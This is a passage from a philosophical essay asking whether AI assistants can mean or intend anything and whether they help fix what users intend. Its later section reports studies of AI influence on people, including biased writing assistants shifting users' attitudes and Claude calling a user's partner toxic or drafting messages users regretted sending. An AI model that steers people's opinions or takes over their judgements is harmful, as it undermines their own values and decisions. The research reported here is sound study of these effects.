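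Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people could learn so much from meaningless outputs by comparing them to an ant's trail that happens to trace out an English sentence in the sand. A passer-by can read the sentence by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds in it "ersatz meaning". On this view, Nadia's assistant produced a string of characters without interpreting "local", and Nadia gave the string a meaning when she read it as a set of rules. The third premise would then be false for this kind of assistant.

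Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that the outputs are meaningless. They point out that we can accuse ChatGPT of misleading Guinzburg only if its sentence meant that it was reading her essays. They also think that words can have a meaning their speaker didn't intend. In one example, a doctor means to remind his child about a test at 4pm but accidentally sends the message to a nurse. The nurse carries out a procedure at 4pm and can fairly say she was following his instructions.

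Despite this disagreement, Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have the intentions needed to communicate. They say that developers tune a chatbot to produce text that scores well on a model of what human raters prefer, and that this won't necessarily favour texts expressing any particular claim. They leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything. Their view therefore allows that the assistant's draft rules were in meaningful English, but gives no reason to think that the assistant meant anything by them. Davidson had allowed for the same combination in 1990.

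### A Davidsonian test that a model might pass

The Czech philosopher Petr Koťátko compares language models with a different part of Davidson's work, his account of what an utterance means on a particular occasion. As Koťátko (2025) explains in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("Structure, Intentions and Speech Automatisms"), Davidson held that someone asserts something when the speaker means it that way and the hearer takes it that way. Koťátko asks whether a model could respond suitably to Mrs. Malaprop without having any intentions. He describes a procedure it could follow:

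1. Register that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are very unlikely words at this point in the conversation.
2. Find the words that would be likely there.
3. Choose the ones that most resemble what she actually said, which gives "arrangement" and "epithets".
4. Put these into her sentence and reply to the corrected version.

A polite guest would reply in much the same way. Koťátko also argues that people often talk automatically, with one sentence prompting the next and no definite intention behind each. He suggests keeping the phrase "stochastic parrot", a well-known label for language models, because we may need it to describe ourselves.

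This poses some difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since they would not want to call ordinary small talk meaningless. They can reply that someone chatting without much thought still has concepts that explain why she uses the words she does. But the answer for a model then depends on whether it has concepts, which Koťátko's procedure doesn't establish. The procedure also doesn't show that a model can help to fix what someone means, since a model that followed it would only recover what Mrs. Malaprop already meant.

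Koťátko ends by predicting that if people routinely ask AI systems questions, dispute their answers and get arguments in reply, it will eventually seem absurd to deny that the systems make assertions. "Assertion" is an everyday word, he says, and experts have no special authority over it. His prediction may well come true. Davidson noted that people already said computers played chess, but he considered this a metaphor because he thought that playing chess required wanting to win, or at least understanding what winning is. Metaphors can become literal, but a change in how we use "assertion" would not give a chatbot any experience of tables or any idea that it could be wrong about them.

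### Beliefs for anything we can interpret?

Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) defends the boldest view in the dispute, that sophisticated models like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They think it is a mistake to conclude from low-level computational details that a model is "just" a machine of some kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about tokens starts from such details. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a chatbot may already be able to believe that Nadia is mistaken.

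Interpretationism offers another way to reach a similar conclusion. Suppose a software agent finds that a train isn't running and books a seat on a bus. The easiest explanation is that the agent wanted to get its user to a meeting and believed the train was cancelled. In a passage Koťátko quotes, Dennett recommends predicting what something will do by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this method works across a wide enough range of situations, an interpretationist may say that the agent needs nothing more to have beliefs.

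Koťátko notes that someone can use Dennett's method without accepting that the system really has beliefs. Davidson's example of the heat-seeking missile shows that a useful explanation of this kind can be false. But the missile does only one thing, and a much simpler explanation accounts for it. An agent that plans trips, drafts rules and revises both in response to complaints is harder to dismiss in this way.

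This route creates a problem for the larger argument about AI. If being interpretable is enough for the assistant, it should also be enough for Nadia. She would then not need an actual interpreter to have intentions, and Davidson's first premise would lose its support. If thinkers do need a history of talking with others about a shared world, the first premise is secure, but the assistant needs such a history too. Someone could still hold that a second speaker is necessary and that some AI systems qualify, but they would have to apply the same test to the AI and to Nadia.

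### Does the AI pass on what other people mean?

Perhaps an AI doesn't have to mean anything itself, because it passes on meanings that came from people. Davidson's suggestion about the programmer was a simple version of this idea. It works well for a bank's form letter, which can address a customer as "you" because the bank's staff designed it to. Stone and Stojnić argue that it doesn't work for today's chatbots. When ChatGPT referred to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", no designer had decided that these words should refer to her essays.

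The people who wrote the training text are better candidates. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald have suggested that a model's outputs get their meaning from people in a roughly similar way. Mandelkern and Linzen rely instead on the fact that people can borrow a name. In their example, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt, Lucy learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable website that credits him with one of Gödel's theorems. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. If Lucy can refer to Peano this way, perhaps a language model can too.

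Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. They also criticise a proposal from Cappelen and Dever's earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of the information it received in training. On this proposal, if most of the training text containing the name "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot might refer to the boxer when it tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score.

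Lucy borrows the name "Peano" from other speakers, but she has met people and done some mathematics, so she understands what kind of thing a mathematician is. A text-only model has had to borrow all its words, including "person", "number" and "table". Davidson allowed that many thoughts are connected to their objects indirectly, but he thought the most basic ones must involve causal contact with things in the world.

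*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes more precisely how a model is connected to the people who wrote its training text. It treats each sentence m in that text as a sample from a distribution q(m | E), where E is everything the members of a society have perceived and done. When the model learns to predict text, it approximates p(m), the probability of each sentence averaged over all the experiences that might have led someone to write it. On this account, the model learns about the world indirectly, through many people's experiences of it, which is why the paper calls it a collective world model.

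The averaging matters for triangulation because an interpreter needs to connect what someone says with the circumstances in which they say it. A model can learn that people who mention rain often mention umbrellas, but p(m) doesn't record whether it was raining when a particular person wrote "It's raining". Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a related point by imagining a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with exactly the same statistical patterns as English text, a model would learn the same thing from it.

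Such speakers may not be possible. If their word "rain" meant sunshine, they would presumably write less about umbrellas, unless the meanings of "umbrella" and many other words changed to match. But if some reinterpretation preserved every pattern in what they wrote, the text alone could not rule it out. Davidson thought that two people avoid this difficulty by responding to things they can both see.

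Even if the assistant does pass on what other people mean, it is unclear who the second person in Nadia's triangle would be. A telephone also passes on what other people say, but the colleague at the other end can respond to her. The people who wrote the training text can't, and most of them have never heard of her. They are more like the wider community in Burge's social externalism, which Davidson rejected.

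Their usage also may not settle Nadia's case. People use "local" in different ways, and neither they nor the raters whose preferences shaped the assistant were writing about the students who commute to her town's college. Other people's words may explain why the assistant could write rules for a library at all, but nobody else had decided that these students should get in. Something in the assistant's processing led to that result, so the question is still whether that processing amounts to interpretation.

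### A child who learns to talk with an AI

Nadia could talk long before she used an AI, so a child who couldn't yet talk would be a harder test. Suppose people look after a girl but never speak where she can hear them, and she learns all her first words from an AI system.

If an AI system only hears a child, it can praise her for making a sound like "table", but it can't tell whether there is a table in front of her, so her sound might never become connected with tables. If it also has a camera, it can say "Yes, table!" only when she makes the sound near a table. This reproduces most of Davidson's example of the child and the adult, with the system in the adult's place.

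The adult in Davidson's example already knew the difference between being right and being wrong. If the system doesn't, Davidson's view implies that the girl has acquired some useful habits but doesn't yet have any thoughts. Suppose she then meets a visitor. She points and says "table", and he looks, sees a table and understands her. They talk every day that week. On Davidson's view, her word meant nothing when he arrived and came to mean something as they talked, although she may have used it in the same way throughout. The Swampman case raised a similar difficulty, but the girl has spent years among real tables, so Davidson can't say that she has had no contact with them.

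Most plausibly, the girl can mean table by "table" without having had a second speaker. This fits the earlier objections to the triangulation argument, which left it open that a person could think without ever having talked to anyone. The visitor's success shows only that he can interpret the girl, not what the system means, so it doesn't establish that the system was a genuine second speaker. It is also hard to say that the people behind the system's training taught her from a distance, since none of them saw the table she was pointing at or heard what she said.

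Even then, what she means could depend on the AI. Suppose the system can't distinguish low tables from stools and says "Yes, table!" for both. She would learn a word that covers both, so she would be using her own word correctly when she first called a stool a "table" in front of the visitor. As with the man who learned "dog" from cogs, her word would apply to the kinds of things she learned it from, and the system would have determined which things those were. A picture book that labelled stools as tables could have the same effect without interpreting her.

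## How could a conversation settle what someone intends?

A man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. Davidson uses this example in *Intending* (1978) to show that what someone intends depends on what he wants and believes. The man boarded a plane to Ontario without intending to. If a flight attendant had taken him for an Ontarian on his way home, she would have been wrong.

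Nadia's case is harder, because nothing she wanted or believed settled whether "local" included the commuting students. The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that what is true of simple thoughts is also true of intentions. If an interpreter can help fix what someone's word "table" is about, perhaps the assistant could help fix what Nadia intended. That depends partly on what an intention is.

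### Intentions as all-out judgements

Davidson had once hoped to explain intentions without treating intending as a separate state of mind. On that view, someone who nails two boards together with the intention of building a squirrel house is simply doing so because she wants a squirrel house and believes that nailing the boards will help. But a person can intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or ever picking up a hammer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, cases like this changed Davidson's mind, and almost all later work has followed him in accepting that intending is a separate state.

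He considers three things that the state might be and rejects each of them:

- Forming an intention isn't saying something, even to oneself. Promises and commands are public performances, but people can form intentions without performing anything.
- Intending to do something isn't believing that one will do it. Someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may doubt that it is working, but he still intends to make ten. And an approaching squall gives a sailor a reason to reef the sail without being evidence that she will.
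- Intending isn't just wanting, because people want to do many things that they don't intend to do. Davidson wants to go to London next week but doesn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more.

On Davidson's account, wanting to eat something sweet is holding that eating it is desirable *in so far as* it is sweet. The same candy might also be poisonous, so eating it can be desirable in one respect and undesirable in another. An intention, by contrast, is what Davidson calls an all-out judgement, that an action of a certain kind is desirable in the light of all the person's reasons.

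Nadia could think that letting the students in would be desirable in so far as it filled the room, and undesirable in so far as it left residents with fewer seats, without ever having weighed one against the other. She would then have wants that bear on the students but no all-out judgement about them, and so no intention about them.

Most intentions leave some details open. If Nadia intends to buy a lamp and hasn't decided which, any lamp will do. Her instruction was open in a different way, because when she gave it, nothing settled whether letting the students in would carry it out or go against it.

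Davidson compares an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems best, given what the person now believes. Someone who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow assumes she will be hungry. She wouldn't have the intention without this assumption, but it isn't part of what she intends. Nadia may similarly have assumed that only residents would want to use the reading room. Once the draft rules mention students, she has to judge again. This supports the sceptic's view that she then formed a second, more exact intention, but it leaves open whether the assistant did more than cause that intention.

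In *Davidson on Pure Intending*, Hossein Khani (2021) reads Davidson as making intention depend on a first-person judgement. On this reading the assistant's role looks small, because it can influence Nadia's judgement but can't make it for her. But her judgement also needs content, and some of that content may depend on other speakers. On Davidson's view, a sailor can't intend to reef a sail without many beliefs about sails and wind. Davidson also points out that beliefs and desires have the same sentences as their objects. So whatever fixes what "local" covers in Nadia's belief that most local people walk to the library should also fix what it covers in her intention, and to that extent the fourth premise is right.

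### A test for co-constitution

Someone Nadia talks with might contribute to what she intends by limiting what she can mean, by agreeing with her on something her words left open, or by relying on their own values to work out what she wants. In each case, we need a way to tell whether that person helps constitute her intention or merely causes it.

Suppose we hold fixed everything about Nadia up to a certain moment, including her dispositions, what she has done, and everything she has seen, heard and read. We then vary only the facts about her interlocutor, such as whether it understands anything, how it takes her words and what it values. If her intention has the same content whatever those facts are, the interlocutor was at most a cause. If the content changes with them, the interlocutor is part of what gives her intention its content.

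P has to include the words that reached Nadia but not who or what produced them. If P included their source, we could never vary a past interlocutor, and we need to because Davidson may be right that it matters whether a real speaker was there.

The test can support co-constitution. Suppose a colleague tells Nadia to ring Ellis about the roof, and she has never heard of Ellis. If the colleague had used the same words with a different Ellis in mind, Nadia would have intended to ring a different man. An assistant that took the name from an email could help fix her intention in the same way, because the man she intends to ring would depend on which Ellis the email was about. But the assistant would then be passing on a name, as a note on her desk might, rather than interpreting her.

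### What an audience lets a speaker mean

In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument" and insists that a word means whatever he chooses. The philosopher Alfred MacKay accused Keith Donnellan of holding the same view. Donnellan replied that nobody can intend to achieve something by means they think can't work. A speaker therefore can't intend to mean something by her words unless she expects her audience to take them that way. He remarked that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him.

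Davidson agrees in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986). Humpty Dumpty fails because he knows that Alice can't work out what he means, whereas Donnellan's readers had just read the dispute about "glory". Davidson explains the difference with the prior and passing theories he also applies to Mrs. Malaprop. A speaker's prior theory is her view of how the hearer is ready to interpret her, and her passing theory is how she intends the hearer to interpret her this time. The two can differ only if she thinks the hearer can get from the first to the second.

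This is how an assistant might limit what Nadia can mean. If for months it has used "local" only for residents of the town, she can't just tell it to keep the room for local people and mean to include the students. She would have to give it a clue, perhaps by adding "and the college lot too".

This applies to conventional speech as well. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson's Wittgenstein*, quotes Davidson's remark that even someone who talks as everyone else does intends her hearers to understand her in a certain way, and that this intention depends on how she thinks they will understand her. The remark comes from *The Social Aspect of Language* (1994), in which Davidson answers Michael Dummett, who thought that a shared language is more basic than any one person's way of speaking. On Dummett's view, it would presumably be English that limits what Nadia can mean by "local", and the assistant would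 matter only as one more user of English. On Davidson's, the particular audience matters. (According to Lepore and Ludwig, it was unclear whether the two seriously disagreed in the end.)

Even on Davidson's view, though, the limit on what Nadia can mean comes from what she *expects*. Suppose someone replaces her assistant, without her knowing, with a system that takes "local" to include students. She still can't expect to convey that meaning with the word alone, so what she can mean by it hasn't changed.

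In another essay, Davidson says that a speaker can be wrong about what her own words mean, because this depends partly on the clues she has given her interpreter. He adds that it can also depend on what evidence she justifiably believes the interpreter has. This seems to give the hearer more of a role, but both factors are facts about the speaker and her situation, and neither requires the hearer to have taken her words in any particular way.

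The audience also limits only what a speaker can intend to convey, not what she can intend to do. Davidson imagines Diogenes asking Alexander to stop blocking the sun. Diogenes wants Alexander to understand the request so that he will move, and wants him to move so that posterity will have a good anecdote. If Alexander had known no Greek, Diogenes couldn't have intended to ask him in Greek, but could still have intended to get him out of the way. Nadia, too, could intend to let the students in even if she couldn't tell her assistant so.

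How the assistant understands Nadia's words does affect whether she has *communicated*. As Hossein Khani explains, Davidson measures a speaker's success by whether the hearer understands her as she intended. Nadia had no intention about the students that the assistant could match, so on that point she neither succeeded nor failed. After she accepts the draft, she will expect the assistant to count students as local, and next time she will have to say so if she wants to leave them out. The conversation has changed what she can convey with "local", but it did so by changing her expectations.

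### Whose values measure a desire?

Suppose a woman is selling her house and wonders which of two buyers wants it more. Davidson starts from this problem in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (1986). One way of assigning numbers might give the first buyer a gain of 10 from getting the house and the second a gain of 2. If we multiply all the second buyer's numbers by 10, he gains 20, but we would still predict the same choices from him. The seller therefore can't work out from the buyers' choices how to put both of them on one scale.

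She could decide to treat each buyer's best outcome as equally good and each buyer's worst as equally bad. Davidson objects that this would be a decision about fairness, and he wants a basis for the comparison that nobody has to choose. He finds it in the way people work out what others want. An interpreter has to suppose that the other person's preferences are largely consistent, and that similar causes usually lead the two of them to value similar things. She uses her own values as a yardstick because she couldn't make sense of someone who shared almost none of them, not because she thinks they are better than anyone else's.

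This claim concerns what the other person wants as well as how strongly they want it. If Nadia closes the window whenever the traffic gets loud, an interpreter who also dislikes noise will naturally suppose that she wants quiet. Someone who enjoyed noise could still reach the same conclusion if Nadia also turned off the radio and hushed her visitors. Davidson says other considerations often override the presumption of shared values.

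Davidson thinks the interpreter's yardstick does not make the result less objective, because we have no other idea of what desires are "really" like to contrast with the best interpretation. But good interpreters with different views of what a library is for might disagree about Nadia's "local". If each interpretation were as correct as an interpretation can be, she would have intended both to admit the students and to keep them out. So only the part on which good interpreters agree can be correct. That part should be large, because anyone who can interpret Nadia must share many of her values, and therefore many of her other interpreters' values.

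When the interpreter is an AI, it isn't obvious whose values are involved. They might be the assistant's own, if it has any. Otherwise they might come from the people who wrote its training text, the raters whose preferences shaped its answers, or the company that decided what to reward. Davidson says that people don't, in any ordinary sense, choose the norms they use to interpret others. The assistant may not have chosen its leanings either, but other people partly chose them and could soon change them.

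Suppose the company updates the assistant while Nadia is asleep, and it now favours busy reading rooms over residents. If its values helped to fix what she intends, her intention would have changed overnight without anything happening to her. That is very hard to believe, and it would be just as hard to believe if her interpreter were a colleague who had changed his mind about libraries overnight. An interpreter's values can affect how well it understands her and what it suggests, but by this test they do not help to fix what she intends.

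### A suggestion, a new concept and a gap

The test is easiest to apply when Nadia adopts a suggestion. The assistant proposes reserving two tables for students, which she had never considered, and she decides to do it. She could have formed the same intention after reading the same sentence in a leaflet, so the assistant only caused her intention.

An assistant can also teach Nadia a new concept. Davidson distinguishes learning a new word for a concept one already has from learning a new concept along with the word, which he considers far deeper. Suppose Nadia doesn't know what foxing is. It is brown spotting on old paper, easier to recognise than to define. She photographs fifty stained pages, and the assistant tells her which are foxed. She can then sort pages herself, and she forms the intention to repair the foxed books. She couldn't have had that intention before the lessons.

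The fifty answers helped to give her intention its content. If some had been different, her word might have covered mildew too. But she would have learned to sort the pages in the same way if a human conservator had given her the same answers about them, or if the answers had been printed on the backs of the photographs. So it didn't matter whether the teacher was interpreting her.

It would matter which assistant taught her if she deferred to it. Suppose she intends to repair whichever books the assistant *would* classify as foxed. Two systems might give her the same fifty answers and disagree about the fifty-first page. Which books she has to repair to do what she intends then depends on which system she is using, even though nothing about her is different. The assistant's classifications matter here because she chose to defer to them, and she could stop deferring by deciding to trust her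 own eye. Similarly, Nadia could have told the assistant to go by whatever it usually means by "local", but in the original case she didn't.

Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, would say that this discussion leaves out the learner's own experience. He thinks Davidson neglects speakers' immediate awareness of what they mean. A theory might fit everything a speaker does and still conflict with what she takes her words to mean.

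Davidson gives speakers some authority over their own meaning. He imagines two people with no common language who have to learn to communicate. If the listener can interpret the speaker at all, the speaker's words generally mean what he intends, because there is no wider group of hearers whose language he could be misusing. This is a reason to trust speakers, but it doesn't explain what their grasp of a meaning consists in, which is what Smith wants to know.

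Smith builds his answer on another of Davidson's remarks, that a teacher may think she is passing on a word's existing meaning, while for the learner the sound is only now acquiring one. On Smith's account, the learner gives the sound its meaning while she and the teacher attend to the same thing. From then on the sound brings that experience back to her, and when other people use the word, she hears it as meaning what it means to her.

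But Smith also says that what the learner means depends on what is in the teacher's mind. If so, an assistant without a mind couldn't have taught Nadia what foxing is. Smith cites evidence that infants attach a meaning securely to a word only when they can follow where an adult is looking. But an infant has only the adult's visible behaviour to go on, so this shows that signs of attention matter, not that there has to be a mind behind them. An adult like Nadia needs even less help, since she only has to know which page each answer is about.

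When Nadia reads the draft rules, she may feel that letting the students in is what she meant all along. Even on Smith's view, which might seem to support her, a person can mean only what others could know her to mean. Nothing Nadia was disposed to say or do would have revealed that meaning, so her feeling is better evidence that she agrees with the draft than that she meant this from the start.

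The draft settles what Nadia's intention had left open, but the assistant's interpretation of her makes no difference to the result. Suppose the assistant had taken "local" to mean residents only, and a software fault had inserted the line that lets the students in. Nadia would still have read the same words, accepted them and come to intend the same thing.

The assistant probably didn't settle what Nadia intended just by taking her words in one way, before she had read anything. Suppose she had sent the same instruction to two assistants, and only one took it to include the students. If each had settled what she intended, she would have had conflicting intentions. Someone could reply that what she intended was relative to each assistant, but that doesn't tell us what Nadia intended. It is simpler to say that she had not yet formed an intention about the students.

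Followers of Verheggen may object that Nadia and the assistant could have reached an agreement, as two speakers do when they settle which aspect of a rabbit the word "gavagai" is about. Suppose the assistant asks about people who take evening classes. Nadia wants to include them, but not people who come for a single lecture, and the assistant then asks about students who have dropped out. They end up with a rule that neither had in mind at the start. A random text generator could not have agreed to anything, even if it had produced the same replies by chance.

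That is true, and with the random generator Nadia would be wrong to think that she shared a use of "local" with anyone. But she would still have understood each question, answered it and learned to apply the rule at the door. Her partner's understanding affects whether they share the rule, but not what she intends when she follows it. Davidson may be right that nobody could settle the use of their first word on their own, but Nadia already has plenty of other words she can use to state the rule, such as "enrolled" and "evening".

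### Spouses and editors

The test gives the same result when the partner is human. A novelist asks her editor to make an ending quieter, but she hasn't decided whether she wants shorter sentences or less violence. He cuts a gunshot from the last page, and she says this is exactly what she wanted. If a typesetting error had removed the gunshot and she had liked the result just as much, she would now have the same intention for the ending.

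Suppose a wife tells her husband that they should live nearer to their family, and he starts looking at houses within an hour of her mother's. She hadn't thought about whose family she meant, but she likes the idea. After twenty years of marriage, he is probably much better than an AI at guessing what she will accept, and she may be more willing to take his advice. But she would have come to intend the same move if an actor had impersonated him and said the same things without her noticing.

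Her husband can contribute something else, because the two of them can agree to move. If he is only humouring her, they have no joint plan, even if she can't tell. She still intends to move, but is wrong to think they have decided on it together. This fits Davidson's contrast between promising, which is a public performance, and forming an intention, which isn't. An assistant could have a similar part in a joint plan with Nadia only if it could commit itself to something, and drafting rules for her reading room doesn't show that it can.

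## What is known about people who do much of their talking with AI?

Most of the conversations in which Nadia forms plans and explains her words are with her assistant. If hardly anyone lives like this, the argument about AI and intentions concerns a rare case or a future one.

### How many people are like Nadia?

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The average user therefore sent about 26 messages a week, probably fewer than the number of remarks most people make to others in a morning.

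Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort about a million ChatGPT messages. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%, mainly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

Nadia's planning wouldn't fall under that heading. Her request for rules would probably count as writing or practical guidance. Those two categories and looking for information made up nearly 80% of conversations. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users supplied text for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change, so they had already put something into words, whereas Nadia supplied one sentence and got back a set of rules.

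People also seem to widen their use over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that they gradually raised more subjects, including health and mental health. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing made up 53.7% of conversations in November 2023, but that users later turned increasingly to conversational, reflective and personal topics. *Bowling with ChatGPT* treats a wider range of topics as a possible sign of reliance. The sign is uncertain, because someone who asks ChatGPT about many subjects might still ask another person about each of them first.

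Some people may also talk to ChatGPT all day, even though the average is 26 messages a week. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants could talk to it about whatever they liked. The more these participants used it, the larger the share of their conversations that was small talk. They might therefore find ChatGPT familiar company without forming their plans with it. Companion apps, which people use mainly for conversation, may have more users like Nadia, but ChatGPT's figures don't cover those apps.

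In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during about a week in December 2025. One group of conversations showed severe reliance. These users went back and forth with Claude from 40 to more than 300 times about medicine, law, parenting, work and everyday life, and asked such things as whether to shower or eat first. Some avoided other sources of help or mentioned none. But for privacy reasons the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't tell how many such people there were or whom else those people talked to.

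Some people therefore probably have an AI as their main conversation partner, but nobody knows how many. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people discuss with AI to what they discuss with everyone else, and chat logs contain only the conversations with AI.

### Opinions that follow the suggestions

The best experimental evidence that AI can change what people think comes from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions expressed in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

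Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

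Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift in their attitudes, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers attribute the effect to people effectively writing the biased opinion themselves, which can lead them to hold it. This can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, people's attitudes shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text.

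Both studies show that AI suggestions caused new attitudes, but not whether those attitudes replaced earlier ones. One participant might have had a firm view about felons voting, which the assistant weakened, while another might never have thought about the matter until she started to type. Only the second would resemble Nadia. Asking participants for their views beforehand would help a little, but people will answer a survey question even when they have no opinion.

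*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an AI assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and build on what the AI presents. Nadia did much the same with the draft rules, and one would expect an open question to be settled this way. But a writer who reacts to suggestions might also overlook an opinion she already had and would have remembered if she had been writing alone, in which case the question was never open.

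AI help also affects what other people take a writer to think. Unlike *Reactive Writers*, which is about the writer, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about readers. They form different impressions of writers and their opinions when the writers have used AI. Someone who knew Nadia mainly through emails that her assistant had polished might misjudge what she wants, even if her own attitudes hadn't changed.

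### From "delve" to "mug"

People also pick up words from chatbots. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often, and the word soon spread in scientific writing, where people may have pasted it in. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined whether people also began to say it. In a revised version of the study, they transcribed podcasts published up to April 2026 and kept 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted.

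Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release. From 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. It later fell to about 15% below the estimate, after people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models stopped using it so often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates.

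An earlier study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks. Speakers often prepare their talks, so this is weaker evidence about spontaneous speech. We also can't tell from a word count whether a speaker used "significant" to mean "important" or in its statistical sense.

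Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people that closely resembles Davidson's scene with the child and the table. Each participant played a game in which a chatbot described a picture and the participant had to find it. The researchers had told the chatbot which of two near-synonyms to use, for example "mug" or "cup". After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Other researchers have found an effect of about the same size when people talk to each other.

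The experiment shows that people chose a word more often, but not that its meaning changed. The participants already knew both words, and "mug" probably meant to them what it had always meant. To find a change like the one in Nadia's "regular", the researchers would have had to show people a range of vessels, from a thick beer mug to a thin teacup, and ask which ones were mugs. If people who had played with different chatbots gave different answers, they would have acquired different meanings as well as different habits.

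### Handing over a judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude in which a user might come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or let it make a decision that ought to depend on the user's own values. They call each possibility a "potential" for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

Severe cases of the first kind occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases of the other two kinds each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. But moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. In some conversations Claude called the partner toxic, told the user to leave, or wrote messages that the user apparently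 sent word for word.

Another version of Claude did the rating, and it came within one level of a human's rating in more than 95% of cases. This is a lenient standard because the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between relationships and software.

Some conversations also contained evidence of harm. In about one conversation in 5,500, a user had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. In one group of such cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". These are cases of AI causing an action, and the regret suggests that the person had wanted something else all along. (They might also have discovered what they wanted only when they saw how badly the message went down.)

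Sharma and colleagues found no case in which someone had clearly adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values. They caution that it may still have happened, since they could detect it only if the user complained in the same conversation. The method would also miss people like Nadia because it relies on a conflict between what the AI supplied and what the person already valued. If a person hadn't settled a question, the AI's answer had nothing to conflict with, so she would have no reason to complain and might even be pleased. Users did give a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, but they may just have enjoyed hearing that they were right.

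In a laboratory study reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. Because they had answered before seeing the AI's answer, these are cases of one judgement replacing another, although some of the first answers may have been little more than guesses.

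### How often does the AI ask?

Nadia's assistant could have asked her about the students before it drafted anything. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models ask such questions first. "Grounding" is their term for what people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. They used an automated classifier to label turns in two collections of conversations with AI and in a third where a person played the assistant.

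The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than people to clarify, but this compares assistants with users. The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns. A larger difference was in giving users more than they had asked for, which the AI did in 45% of its turns and the human assistants in 5%. The tasks weren't the same, so none of these comparisons is exact.

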